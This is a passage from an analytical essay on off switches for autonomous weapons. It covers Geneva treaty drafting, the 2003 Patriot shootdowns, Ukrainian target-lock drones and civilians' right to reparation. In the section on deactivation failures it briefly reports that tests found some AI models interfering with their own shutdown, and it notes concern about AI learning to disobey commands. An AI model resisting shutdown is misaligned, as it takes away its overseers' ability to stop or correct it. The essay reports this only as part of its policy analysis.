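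By then the department had changed its targeting doctrine. The April 2026 version foresees systems in which AI initiates actions and a person monitors. It also says, in a passage quoted by NDTV, that the speed of future war "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". It warns against relying too heavily on AI output and holds commanders responsible for effects and timing, whichever automated tool they use.

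Doctrine does not override the directive, and a chapter about the future does not require anyone to build anything. The chapter still matters for the duty to call off an attack. When a person has to start each strike, doing nothing protects the civilian, but when the machine starts it, the civilian is killed unless the person monitoring it intervenes. The monitor needs enough time and information to notice the mistake, yet the main purpose of having the machine start strikes is to make the process faster. Outsiders cannot check how the doctrine deals with this because the latest public version dates from 2018.

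### The clause in the Geneva draft

The GGE on LAWS, the CCW's expert group on autonomous weapons, has worked on a deactivation rule that would apply to many armed forces. Paragraph III.7 of its December 2025 draft lists measures through which states "should" ensure human judgement and control. Under item D, they should ensure that these weapons can be "deactivated in a timely manner and/or" carry a mechanism for self-destruction, self-deactivation or self-neutralisation.

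The "and/or" lets a state build a switch that a person operates, a mechanism that needs no person, or both. The munition with a forty-minute timer and no radio link satisfies the item and still hits the lorry. The option is understandable, since an enemy can jam a radio command. But a timer and a switch protect different people, so a rule that accepts either leaves one group unprotected.

The word "should" makes the whole item a recommendation. A state that builds neither a switch nor a timer would only be ignoring advice, even if the text became a treaty with this wording. Other parts of the draft use "must" or "shall", so the negotiators knew the difference. A state that follows the advice only has to make sure that someone "can" deactivate the weapon. Like the Pentagon's principle, the item gives no guidance on when an operator should do so.

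By September the chair had reworded the item, which was now paragraph 38D. The United Arab Emirates' delegate said that, under the new version, people should be able to deactivate or neutralise these weapons "in a timely manner". She supported it because a commander needs a way to stop a system that departs from its task or from the law.

The American delegate objected to the word "timely". According to the United Nations transcript, he said that humanitarian law "does not abstractly impose time limits on the operation of weapon systems". He seems to have read the word as a limit on how long a weapon may run, but it could equally mean that the weapon must stop soon after someone gives the order. He proposed borrowing from the rule on anti-vehicle mines, so that states would take feasible measures to deactivate a weapon once it no longer served its military purpose.

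That test works for a mine in a field after the front has moved on, but it works poorly for the lorry. A munition about to hit the wrong vehicle still has a military purpose, because there may be a real radar two kilometres up the road. The United States also proposed a second clause that fits the lorry much better, on feasible measures to redirect, suspend or cancel an engagement where the rules on attack require it. This is close to Article 57(2)(b), and the December draft had nothing so specific about an attack already under way. The clause's weakness is the word "feasible". The delegate said that neutralising a weapon or intervening in its operation is sometimes not feasible. If feasibility depends on the weapon an army has chosen, an army can avoid having to intervene by leaving out the radio.

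China's proposal was even looser. It would have states developing these weapons build in deactivation and self-destruction capabilities "as needed", since some small weapons already deactivate themselves when they lose connection.

| Version | What it asks for | When it applies | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft of December 2025 | A way to deactivate the weapon, a built-in mechanism, or both | "In a timely manner", for the switch only | Whether to do it at all ("should"), and which |
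| Chair's version, September 2026 | The ability to deactivate or neutralise | "In a timely manner" | Whether the listed measures are compulsory |
| US proposal on deactivation | Measures to neutralise or deactivate | Once the weapon no longer serves its military purpose | Anything not "feasible" |
| US proposal on engagements | Measures to redirect, suspend or cancel | When the rules on attack require it | Anything not "feasible" |
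| Chinese proposal | Built-in deactivation and self-destruction | Not stated | Whatever is not "needed" |

China's proposal is hard to reconcile with its long-standing position, which treats the off switch as very important. In a 2018 working paper, China listed five features of the weapons it thought the talks should address. One was "impossibility for termination", meaning that nobody can stop the device once it has started. In 2022 it used similar features to define "unacceptable" autonomous weapons, and described acceptable ones as those that people can suspend at any time. A weapon apparently counts as unacceptable only if it has all the features, including indiscriminate effects and the ability to evolve by itself. Few armies would want such a weapon. The criterion sounds stricter than the draft because a missing off switch helps make a weapon unacceptable, but it rules out very little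 that anyone is likely to build.

### A list of duties or a list of examples

Much of the September debate was about the sentence that introduces the list, which would determine whether states had to follow the deactivation clause and the other measures. The ICRC wanted every measure to be compulsory. Its delegate argued that the measures were already a bare minimum, since they gave no figure for the area or time in which an autonomous weapon may operate, and the word "can" required only an ability. The delegate said the measures would "become meaningless" if states diluted them further. Bangladesh and Belgium also wanted firm obligations.

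Israel, Canada, Australia and Finland treated the list as a set of examples. Israel asked for the words "where appropriate", arguing that judgement and control are possible means of complying with humanitarian law, not a rule of that law in themselves. Australia said that it could not support wording that required the measures in all circumstances. Pakistan preferred a binding list but settled for ambiguity, saying, "If we cannot make it mandatory, let's not make it optional either." Norway praised the chair's sentence for making the measures neither mandatory nor optional. Such wording is a good way to reach consensus, but it leaves engineers unsure whether a munition needs a switch.

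Campaigners' positions were closer to the ICRC's. Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), a statement to the session on 1 September, urged states to keep the ability to deactivate or neutralise a weapon, and to adopt the draft as it stood or strengthen it. In March, Stop Killer Robots' *Box IV* (2026) had called for every provision that prevents harm to become a legal requirement. Both organisations also want a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, even if the weapons can be deactivated.

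### What the experts adopted

The group adopted its report by consensus, formally on 4 September. The chair had proposed that evening to "stop the clock", according to the United Nations transcript, and the meeting ended in the early hours of the next day.

Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) says that Russia and the United States were among those who insisted on late changes to the text. These changes removed references to ethical considerations and to weapons being predictable, reliable, explainable and traceable. It does not list deactivation among the removals. According to the United Nations, the chair, Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands, told states the following week that the report specifies how people exercise control and human judgement, along with "relevant measures". Some form of the deactivation clause therefore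 probably survived, but neither account gives its wording, which could include the chair's "in a timely manner", the American "to the extent feasible", or something else.

One of the reported cuts affects deactivation regardless of what the clause now says. The December draft required states to take the measures into account in "design, development, and use", but the final text no longer refers to the design and development of these weapons. An army cannot add a reliable way to stop a munition just before an attack. Designers have to build in the receiver and the safe fuze years earlier, and a text that covers only use leaves that to each state.

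The chair had removed another paragraph the day before adoption, under which states were to refrain from making, acquiring, stockpiling or transferring autonomous weapons that they could not use lawfully. According to the United Nations transcript, he explained that some delegations rejected "shall" as treaty language, while "should" risked weakening existing duties. Austria and Brazil regretted the removal but accepted it.

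Türkiye put its own limits on record before the group adopted the report. It accepted the "must" clauses only as reflecting obligations each state already has, and noted that it has not joined Additional Protocol I. It also denied that its consent made these clauses customary law. A state outside the protocol owes the duty to call off an attack only through custom, so although Türkiye did not reject that duty by name, it left itself room to argue about its extent. It added that "control" does not mean constant direct control of a weapon, and that it opposes using the text as a step towards a binding treaty.

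### Who answers for an incident

The December draft also covered accountability when something goes wrong. Under its fifth part, nobody can transfer responsibility to a machine, and states, parties to a conflict and individuals stay accountable for their decisions about these weapons. States "must" ensure individual accountability, partly by operating the weapons within a responsible human chain of command, and they must prevent and suppress violations. They "should" provide understandable controls, instructions and training to reduce the risk of unintended engagements.

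Paragraph V.5 comes closest to addressing the people harmed. It says states must have effective internal mechanisms for investigating and reporting incidents that may involve violations of humanitarian law, and for taking "appropriate action". In the lorry case, the army would have to investigate the driver's death, because a strike on a civilian vehicle may well involve a violation, even if the inquiry later finds an honest mistake.

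The draft was thus firmer about investigating an incident than about building a way to prevent it. The likely reason is that humanitarian law already requires states to deal with violations, while no existing rule requires an off switch. States that refuse new obligations could therefore accept "must" for investigations but insisted on "should" for the off switch.

But under this mechanism the army investigates itself and reports to itself, and "appropriate action" might be a software patch or a reprimand. The draft does not require the army to tell the driver's family that an inquiry took place or what it found, and it gives them no redress. Some delegations seem to have found even this mechanism too demanding. On 3 September the chair said that he had reduced paragraph 46 to its essence, "without dictating or interfering in internal matters". He did not say what the paragraph covered, but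 it was probably the clause on investigations, which reached further than any other into how armed forces run their own affairs.

Human Rights Watch also complains that the final report refers only to humanitarian law, whereas earlier drafts covered all international law. The chair described the standard slightly differently, as international law "applicable in armed conflict", a phrase the United States had proposed. Norway took that phrase to include human rights law wherever it applies in war, and Australia took it to include the law of state responsibility. Either reading gives a victim's lawyer more law to rely on than humanitarian law alone.

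### Two more years

The report left the convention's member states to decide what kind of instrument the text should become. By September, Human Rights Watch had counted 76 states in favour of negotiating a binding treaty, including 70 of the convention's 128 members. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed starting those negotiations at the Seventh Review Conference, which opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026.

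The UN conference on "killer robots" ended before dawn on 21 November with a mandate to "elaborate" an instrument by 2028, according to an Associated Press report carried by WFTV. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that some delegations had refused the word "negotiate", according to the conference's president. The experts will also recommend the instrument's legal form, and A News reports that a binding protocol remains possible.

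The convention works by consensus, so a single member can block a decision. Around 100 countries wanted binding rules fairly soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, which relies on Reuters. Russia had told a preparatory meeting in September that existing law fully covers these weapons and that each state should choose its own forms of human control. In November, diplomats accused Russia of deliberate obstruction but thought that the Americans had looked for a compromise, according to Antena 3's *„Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*, a Romanian summary of Guardian reporting. The summary contradicts itself on Europe, describing European and NATO states as open to a new protocol but then naming Britain, France and Germany among those that preferred a non-binding agreement.

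Izumi Nakamitsu, the United Nations disarmament chief, called the mandate a "significant achievement" and stressed that a binding treaty was still possible. The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity. It wants a treaty that bans unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that directly target people, and restricts the rest. It noted that, in a General Assembly committee the month before, 163 states had backed negotiations. Stop Killer Robots called the mandate "watered-down", which seems fair, since two more years of talks under the same consensus rule let the states that resisted firm wording in September do so again.

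If a majority of states loses patience with the talks, it can make a treaty elsewhere, as states did for anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. Such a treaty could change the "should" on deactivation to a "must", but the United States, Russia and Israel joined neither of the earlier two treaties.

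## When deactivation works and when it fails

An off switch protects civilians only if five steps succeed in turn, usually in the middle of a battle. A person or device must notice the fault, judge it serious enough to act on, and send a command. The command must then reach the weapon, and the weapon must stop without doing new damage. If each step succeeds nine times in ten, independently of the others, all five succeed only about 59 per cent of the time.

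### From the fault to the stop

Noticing the fault is often the hardest step, because a crew usually sees the battlefield through the weapon's sensors and labels. When a loitering munition mistakes a civilian lorry for a radar vehicle, the screen labels it a radar vehicle and nothing looks wrong. The Defense Innovation Board, which drafted the Pentagon's AI principles, wrote in 2019 that AI systems need to "know when they do not know something", and that this required more research.

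If the software cannot detect its own mistakes, people have to watch a machine that is nearly always right. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017) quotes an American general who described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory with more than 35 years' experience of air defence, concluded that people are "very poor" at monitoring automated systems and stepping in when needed.

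The weapon goes on attacking while the operator works out whether the software has failed or has detected something he missed, and while he gets a superior's permission to act, if he needs it. According to Hawley, operators who have handed routine work to a machine are slower both to spot an abnormal situation and to take back control.

The command to deactivate a system can fail because a control may not do what the operator expects. In 2003, an American officer gave an order meant only to prepare a weapon to fire, and the weapon fired.

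The command then has to arrive, which jamming, a hill or a badly placed antenna can prevent.

Finally, the weapon has to respond to the command and come to rest safely. A deactivated munition still falls somewhere, possibly with a live warhead. Tests have also found some AI models interfering with their own shutdown. Even without such interference, the Board thought it "no easy task" to interrupt a system that is still learning without spoiling what it learns.

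### A worked example

The following figures are invented. A group of munitions makes two attacks a minute, and its software is faulty from the start of the mission. The crew needs a minute and a half to notice the fault, decide what to do and stop the munitions. The radio link works on 80 per cent of missions. On the rest it is down throughout, and the munitions keep attacking until a built-in timer makes them inert after 20 minutes.

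With a perfect link, the group makes 2 × 1.5 = 3 attacks after the fault. With the imperfect one, the expected number is:

2 × (0.8 × 1.5 + 0.2 × 20) = 10.4

In four missions out of five, the crew stops the munitions after three attacks. In the other one, the link fails and the munitions make 40. Link failures account for 8 of the 10.4 attacks expected per mission on average, so the link is the best place to look for improvements.

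| Change to the example | Calculation | Expected attacks after the fault |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 × (0.8 × 1.5 + 0.2 × 20) | 10.4 |
| Crew reacts twice as fast | 2 × (0.8 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 20) | 9.2 |
| Link works 90% of the time | 2 × (0.9 × 1.5 + 0.1 × 20) | 6.7 |
| Timer runs for 5 minutes | 2 × (0.8 × 1.5 + 0.2 × 5) | 4.4 |
| Crew misses half of all faults | 2 × (0.4 × 1.5 + 0.6 × 20) | 25.2 |

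Shortening the timer to five minutes helps far more than doubling the crew's speed, but it also makes munitions that work properly go inert after five minutes. Each group then makes 10 attacks instead of 40, so the army needs four groups to do the work of one.

The timer could instead restart whenever the munitions receive a signal from the crew. Munitions without faults would then run for the full 20 minutes if the link worked and for five if it did not, which gives an average of 34 attacks instead of 40. This timer would protect against faults as well as the plain five-minute timer does, but an enemy could end the mission early by jamming the signal.

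The last row of the table matters most because the original calculation assumes that the crew always notices the fault. If the crew misses half of all faults, it stops the munitions only 40 per cent of the time (half of 80 per cent), and the expected number of attacks more than doubles. Even a perfect radio link would not help when the crew doesn't notice the fault.

### The Patriot shootings of 2003

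During the invasion of Iraq, American crews of the Patriot air-defence system shot down two allied aircraft and killed three airmen. Patriot is older than modern AI and the dead were not civilians, but the official inquiries describe in unusual detail people who could have stopped an automated weapon and did not.

Patriot has two operating modes. In semi-automatic mode it fires only if an operator authorises the shot, and in automatic mode it fires unless an operator halts it. An operator can also abort the missile in flight.

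On the night of 22 March, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait. A Patriot crew's radar screen showed it as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, heading straight for them. The crew's equipment sent the aircraft an electronic "identification friend or foe" (IFF) challenge and got no reply. According to the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), the crew had about one minute to decide whether to engage. They fired, and their missile killed both airmen instantly.

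The inquiry found that if the crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed, showing them their mistake. But the Army had trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. The descending Tornado also met the software's criteria for an anti-radiation missile, which were very broad because programmers had based them on missiles from all over the world instead of the known Iraqi threat.

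Several things that could have exposed the mistake were missing or not working. The Tornado's IFF had a fault, most likely a power failure that the cockpit did not display, so the airmen had no reason to follow the procedure for a broken IFF. The battery had not loaded the codes for a simpler IFF mode that all coalition aircraft used. Its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, and the crew could reach headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. The ministry calls this "autonomous" operation, meaning that the battery was working largely on its own, not that a machine was in charge. The ministry judged that the crew would have been more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft if they had had a fuller picture of the airspace.

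The American investigation concluded that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and within the rules (American Forces Press Service, *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'*, 2004). It found no negligence.

Commanders responded by ordering batteries to keep their launchers on standby, which gave them a second look before any shot. This safeguard failed ten days later, when radar interference produced a false track of a ballistic missile and a battalion officer ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." According to Hawley, the officer only wanted to prepare. But the batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired as soon as it was ready. With no ballistic missile to hit, the interceptor homed in on a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

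Central Command's summary gives a different account of the order. According to The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), the summary states that the command centre ordered the launch of two missiles. It also explains well why nobody objected. Two batteries and the command centre had each wrongly identified a missile, and every new report made the others "increasingly confident". They treated the reports as independent confirmations, although all three contained the same mistake.

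An Army board wanted to reprimand the officer for not aborting the missile after launch, since it thought he had enough evidence to abort. Hawley calls this hindsight bias and doubts that the crew knew they had engaged the jet. Central Command decided that no disciplinary action was warranted. Hawley seems right about the officer, because the board expected him to doubt, within seconds, a system the Army had taught its crews to trust.

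Patriot crews had reasons to doubt their screens. A report in the AI Incident Database quotes a CBS account of operators seeing "spurious targets" that the system identified as incoming missiles. The Register (2004) carries a story of a technician from Raytheon, Patriot's manufacturer, bursting in on a crew and shouting, "Don't shoot!"

Nobody stopped the system to save the three airmen because nobody with the power to do so believed anything was wrong. The Defense Science Board (2005), another panel of Pentagon advisers, pointed out that such trust in the system was badly suited to the war. Patriot crews engaged nine ballistic missiles, while coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties. If the software mistook one sortie in 10,000 for a missile, it would report about four false missiles alongside the nine real ones, and nearly a third of alarms would be false. The panel recommended giving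 operators more oversight and control.

After the shootings, the Army learned that the system is not always right and began teaching crews to question its classifications. But Hawley reported in 2017 that similar mistakes still occurred in operational tests, especially when events departed from the script. He warned that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automated.

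### Drones that finish the attack alone

The Patriot crews could contact their missiles but did not know they should deactivate them. Drone pilots in Ukraine often lose contact with the drone just before impact, even though they know what it is attacking.

Many Ukrainian drones have a function called "target lock" that lets them continue an attack after losing contact with the operator. Dmytro Zhluktenko, a former drone operator who is now an analyst with Ukraine's 413th unmanned systems regiment, described it to Business Insider in an interview that HuffPost's *Ucrania combate con drones que siguen solos hasta el objetivo* summarises. The operator marks a target, and the guidance software keeps the drone on it for the last seconds of the flight, even if Russian jamming cuts the link. The Hornet, a strike drone that communicates through a Starlink terminal, can also lose its link to the satellites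 in a steep dive.

That much seems reliable. In *Jamming tvinger frem KI-droner i Ukraina*, the Norwegian journalist Valle (2026) similarly describes drones that people still fly by hand, with neural networks recognising objects and steering the final stretch. Zhluktenko said that all systems now on the battlefield keep a human substantially involved.

Claims of greater independence are harder to check, since they come from one side in the war. Ukraine said that some drones in its June 2025 attack on Russian air bases lost their signal and used AI to continue along a planned route. Their warheads then armed automatically on detecting targets, according to UNIAN's *Українські БпЛА навчилися вражати ціль, навіть коли РФ глушить зв'язок з оператором*. *Russia's Cheap Molniya Drone Is Learning to Strike Without Being Steered* (Litnarovych, 2026) reports that in July 2026 an adviser to Ukraine's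 defence minister said a Russian Molniya drone that had struck a facility had only a camera and a computer on board, with no antenna for an operator to control it. If he is right about the wreck, nobody could have called that drone off after launch.

A person selects the target for a drone with target lock, so it is not an autonomous weapon in the usual sense. Once the link is lost, however, nobody can call off the strike if a civilian approaches the target. That danger lasts only seconds, but it is much greater when a drone has to search for a target by itself. An expert interviewed for UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* described a drone that flies 200 kilometres alone, makes an error on the way and becomes a threat to civilians or its own side. He saw this as a serious limit on complete autonomy.

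Target lock does the opposite of the five-minute timer, since a drone that loses its link finishes the attack instead of going inert. This makes military sense because if every drone shut down on losing contact, Russian forces could defeat them all by jamming alone.

### The case against an unconditional off switch

The Defense Innovation Board considered whether the Pentagon should build AI systems that it can always disable completely. In a footnote, it noted that some existing weapons cannot be turned off or called back after a certain point, and that "setting a higher bar for AI systems could constrain the Department". But it also thought it was reasonable to worry about AI systems learning to disobey commands, and said it had worded its principle as it did for that reason.

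The comparison with existing weapons such as artillery shells holds for a weapon that has locked onto its target, but not for a munition that spends forty minutes searching for one. Three other objections are more serious.

An enemy who can send the stop command can ground a whole fleet of drones at the start of a battle. Engineers can make this harder by encrypting the command and building the receiver so that it accepts only an order to stop. A forged order would then waste munitions but could not aim them at anyone. However, a weapon that rejects every command without the right code will also reject its own side's commands if somebody forgets to load the codes. A similar lapse occurred in 2003, when a Patriot battery went to war without one set of its identification friend-or-foe (IFF) codes. These risks are a reason to design the switch carefully and test it under jamming, but they do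 not justify leaving it out of a weapon that searches for targets.

Switching off a defensive system may itself lead to deaths. The Defense Science Board counted eight of Patriot's nine missile engagements as successes and the ninth as a probable one, and none of the missiles it engaged harmed coalition forces. After the second shooting, the Air Force forbade Patriot units to fire without its specific authorisation, even in self-defence. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for units to ask first, so Hawley says the decision took Patriot "out of the fight". Iraq fired no more missiles that Patriot needed to stop, but if it had, soldiers or civilians on the ground could have died because of the rule that protected pilots.

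This is a good argument against having to switch a defence off at the first sign of trouble, but not against being able to. It also depends on the assumption that a defence can only be on or off. Hawley thought the main problem with Patriot's automatic mode was that it was mostly "all-or-none" and gave operators few points at which to intervene. A better design would let a crew stop attacks on anything that could be an aircraft while still defending against ballistic missiles. That would have protected the Tornado, but not the F/A-18, because the software had labelled the false track a ballistic missile.

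A switch may also lead officials to field poorly tested weapons. If they know that someone can always turn a weapon off, they may accept a fault rate they would otherwise have refused. Patriot's history gives this some support, because the presence of a human operator made the weapon look safer than it was. Hawley writes that for about 20 years the rules required "positive human control" of such systems but never clearly defined it. Developers and users declared the requirement met even when it meant little more than "having a warm body at the system's control station".

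Testing reduces the number of faults and a switch limits the damage from those that remain, so a sensible army insists on both. But this answers the objection only if whoever approves a weapon refuses to count the switch as a substitute for testing. One way to enforce that would be to ask for measured figures on how often a crew notices a planted fault, how long it takes to react and how often the deactivation command arrives under jamming. Landmine law already sets maximum failure rates for the self-deactivation of scattered mines. With similar figures for a munition, an official could do the calculation above before anyone fires it.

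### People and automatic cut-outs on a false alarm

An automatic cut-out inside the weapon needs no radio link and can react in a fraction of a second, but it can also shut down a weapon that is working properly. Suppose a weapon develops a dangerous fault in one mission out of 1,000. A built-in monitor catches 99 per cent of these faults, but it also trips in 1 per cent of healthy missions. Over 1,000 missions, it will shut down about one faulty weapon and ten healthy ones, so roughly ten shutdowns in eleven will be mistakes.

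For the hunting munitions, this trade-off is still worthwhile, at least for civilians, because the army loses ten missions but avoids one in which faulty software might have made 40 attacks. In missile defence, the same monitor would switch off a working system ten times, perhaps while a missile is approaching.

A person who checks each alarm before shutting the weapon down could prevent most needless shutdowns, but a faulty weapon keeps firing during the check. An operator who has seen ten false alarms may also well dismiss a real one.

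Neither a person nor a machine would necessarily have saved the F/A-18. An automatic monitor fed by the same radar would have received the same false track, so nothing would have triggered it. Three groups of people had access to radar data, and all reached the same wrong conclusion. They lacked independent information, such as a reliable list of friendly aircraft in the area. Either an automatic cut-out or an attentive crew could outperform the other if it alone could check targets against such a list.

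People in direct control of weapons can also make this kind of mistake. In March 2026, Kuwaiti forces accidentally shot down three American F-15Es during the war with Iran, and all six crew members survived. *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, reports that at least one Kuwaiti F/A-18 was believed to be responsible, so the error may have been a fighter pilot's.

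The Defense Innovation Board suggested that some systems should request human guidance in situations they can't handle, and that others should halt. That is sensible, but a weapon whose link is jammed will get no reply, so it also needs a default action. A missile defence could reasonably keep engaging the threats it identifies most reliably. A munition still searching for a target should stop, even though this gives the enemy a reason to jam it.

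## The legal right to reparation for civilians harmed in war

If nobody stops the loitering munition and it kills the lorry driver, his family may be entitled to reparation, which is the redress a wrongdoer legally owes for breaking a rule. International law requires a state to repair the harm its breaches cause. But the family can seldom claim in its own name, and no reparation is due if the attack was lawful.

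### Five forms of reparation

Suppose the army broke the law because its commander launched the munition without checking the road. The strike killed the driver, caused his passenger to lose a leg and burned down a farmhouse.

Restitution restores the situation that existed before the wrong. It cannot help the driver, but if soldiers have fenced off the farm since the strike, the army can give the land back.

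Compensation is money for damage that can be given a monetary value. Emanuela-Chiara Gillard's *Reparation for Violations of International Humanitarian Law* (2003) lists examples from a draft of the United Nations principles on the subject, including emotional distress, lost earnings, lost education and the cost of lawyers and medicine. The driver's widow could claim for the lorry and for the wages he would have earned.

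Rehabilitation means care, such as an artificial leg and physiotherapy for the passenger and counselling for the driver's children.

Satisfaction is a form of reparation for injuries that money does not repair. If the army had called the driver a fighter, a minister could publicly apologise and admit that the driver was a civilian.

Guarantees of non-repetition are changes that make another such strike less likely. The army could ground this type of munition until engineers have fixed the software, or forbid launches over roads that nobody has checked.

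The final 2005 version of the UN principles lists all five forms of reparation. The general law of state responsibility has only three: restitution, compensation and satisfaction, according to a summary of Gillard's article in the Nuhanovic Foundation's *Reparations Database*. Under that law, non-repetition is a separate duty and medical bills fall under compensation. This difference may matter to the passenger, because money for an artificial leg is of little use if no clinic nearby can fit one.

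### Who owes reparation, and to whom

Under Article 3 of the Fourth Hague Convention of 1907, a warring state that breaks the convention's rules on land warfare must pay compensation "if the case demands". The state is responsible for everything that members of its armed forces do, even when they disobey orders. Article 91 of Additional Protocol I sets almost the same rule for breaches of the Geneva Conventions and of the protocol itself.

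Neither article specifies who should receive the money. The Dutch lawyer Frits Kalshoven argued from the records of the 1907 conference that the drafters had individual victims in mind. Most courts have rejected that reading, and governments have generally paid other governments.

The articles on state responsibility, which the UN's International Law Commission completed in 2001, apply to breaches of any international rule. They require full reparation for material and moral damage. They cover what states owe one another and do not settle what rights individuals may have.

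*Study on customary international humanitarian law* (Henckaerts, 2005) presents the results of the ICRC's study of customary law, which applies the same duty to war. Rule 150 of the study requires a state responsible for violations of humanitarian law to make full reparation for the loss or injury caused. The study found that the rule also applies in civil wars, which Article 91 does not cover.

Human rights law is more favourable to victims. Treaties such as the European Convention on Human Rights give individuals a right to an effective remedy, and the European Court of Human Rights can order a state to pay them compensation. However, the victim must have been within the state's "jurisdiction", and governments deny that bombing someone abroad brings that person within it.

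| Rule | Who owes | Who may claim | Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hague Convention IV, Article 3 | A warring state that breaks the rules on land warfare | On the prevailing view, another state | Treaty |
| Additional Protocol I, Article 91 | A party to an international conflict that breaks the Geneva Conventions or the protocol | On the prevailing view, another state | Treaty |
| Articles on state responsibility | Any state that breaks international law | The injured state; individual rights left open | Not a treaty, but largely accepted as custom |
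| Customary Rule 150 | A state that violates humanitarian law | Not stated | Custom, according to the ICRC |
| Human rights treaties | The state with jurisdiction over the victim | The victim | Treaty |
| UN Basic Principles of 2005 | A state responsible for gross human rights violations or serious violations of humanitarian law | The victim | Not binding |

The text most favourable to war victims is thus not legally binding. Lawyers have made progress in establishing a right to reparation, but most victims of international crimes still receive none, according to Global Rights Compliance's *Reparations Guide* (2025).

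### Lawful deaths and honest mistakes

None of these rules applies without a breach, so after a lawful strike the driver's family can only hope for an ex gratia payment, which an army makes without admitting liability.

Mistakes are harder to classify. Pacholska (2022), in *Military Artificial Intelligence and the Principle of Distinction*, imagines a base with an automated defence system that flags a group approaching after dark. They are villagers fleeing an attack, carrying machetes for protection. They ignore the warning lights and announcements, human sentries confirm that they look hostile, and the commander approves firing. The commander may have taken every feasible precaution, yet everyone killed is a civilian.

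Some lawyers think the state has broken the principle of distinction anyway. The treaty definition of the war crime of attacking civilians requires wilfulness, while the basic rule simply requires armies to attack only military targets. If the rule has no mental element, a state can break it by honest mistake and owe the villagers' families reparation even though the commander committed no crime. Other lawyers reply that nobody can "direct" an attack against civilians without knowing that they are civilians.

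Pacholska finds modest support for the second view in court rulings and state practice, including a 2005 award by the commission that settled claims from the war between Eritrea and Ethiopia. But she rejects one argument for it, that states must consider honest mistakes lawful because they compensate victims without admitting liability. States also pay for obvious violations without admitting liability, so these payments don't show that states consider honest mistakes lawful.

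The stricter reading seems fairer to victims, since it would make the state pay reparation for its own error without punishing a careful soldier. But courts that have judged air strikes have asked what a reasonable commander could have believed at the time, which leaves the family without reparation if the mistake was reasonable.

### Why victims depend on their own government

Even after a clear breach, a victim's claim under international law traditionally belongs to his country of citizenship. Its government may take up the case, which lawyers call diplomatic protection, but governments often decline for political reasons. The Afghan government, for example, had asked for the foreign troops who bombed its citizens in the cases below, and needed them to stay.

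A government can also waive the claim. In 2012 the International Court of Justice pointed to a century of peace settlements in which states had waived reparations or accepted a lump sum. The court found it difficult to see a binding rule that every individual victim must receive full compensation. Victims also usually can't sue the foreign state in their own country's courts, because states are immune from each other's courts.

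The practical argument for this system is that a war can produce millions of claims, which two governments can settle in one negotiation, while separate lawsuits might bankrupt a defeated country or delay peace. But this argument concerns how to pay victims, and it is much weaker when their government never makes a claim.

Victims have therefore tried the attacker's own courts, with very different results in Germany, the Netherlands and the United States.

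### Kunduz

On 3 September 2009, Taliban fighters in northern Afghanistan hijacked two fuel tankers, which got stuck on a sandbank about seven kilometres from a German base. The fighters brought in people from nearby villages to siphon off the fuel. The ICRC's *ECHR, Hanan v. Germany* reproduces the European Court of Human Rights' findings about what followed. Colonel Georg Klein, the base commander, had video from an aircraft. One of his officers also questioned an informant in at least seven calls, and the informant insisted that only insurgents were present. Two American pilots suggested flying low over the tankers to scatter the crowd, but Klein refused and ordered them to bomb. The dead included Abdul Hanan's two sons, aged 12 and 8.

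Nobody established how many others died. The German parliament's inquiry noted reports of between 14 and 113 civilian deaths. Germany made ex gratia payments to the families of 91 people.

Hanan and another relative sued Germany for compensation and lost in Bonn and Cologne. The Federal Court of Justice rejected their final appeal in October 2016. According to the European Court of Human Rights' *Case of Hanan v. Germany*, it held that individuals could not claim compensation under international law and that German law on state liability did not cover harm to foreigners in combat abroad. It also held that, even if German law did cover such harm, Klein had broken no duty, because he could not have foreseen that civilians were there and had taken all feasible precautions.

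In its *Order of 18 November 2020*, the Federal Constitutional Court accepted the first reason, holding that neither Article 3 nor Article 91 gives individuals a claim. It acknowledged that people now hold rights under international law. Dürr and Talmon (2021), in *German Constitutional Court affirms that only States can bring claims for compensation*, explain that this did not help Hanan because a right not to be unlawfully attacked does not by itself include a right to sue for damages when a state violates it. A treaty has to create that second right, as the European Convention does, and no treaty on the conduct of war has done so.

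The Constitutional Court was more critical of the second reason. Germany's basic rights also bind its authorities abroad, and a claim for compensation can follow from those rights, so courts may be wrong to exclude combat missions altogether. According to Dürr and Talmon, the court accepted in 1996 that international law does not prevent a state from paying individuals directly. Germany could therefore let victims sue under its own law.

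That left the third reason, that there had been no breach, and the court found it neither arbitrary nor unreasonable. Hanan lost because of what Klein had believed. The rule that only states may claim would not have stopped a suit under domestic law.

The parliamentary inquiry had been harder on the colonel, concluding in 2011 that he had partly violated the mission's rules of engagement and should not have ordered the strike, although it found his decision understandable. The federal prosecutor, who dropped the criminal case in 2010, considered such violations irrelevant because, in his view, the mission had voluntarily promised civilians more protection than the law required. A parliament can therefore find that a strike was wrong without giving the bereaved a claim to reparation.

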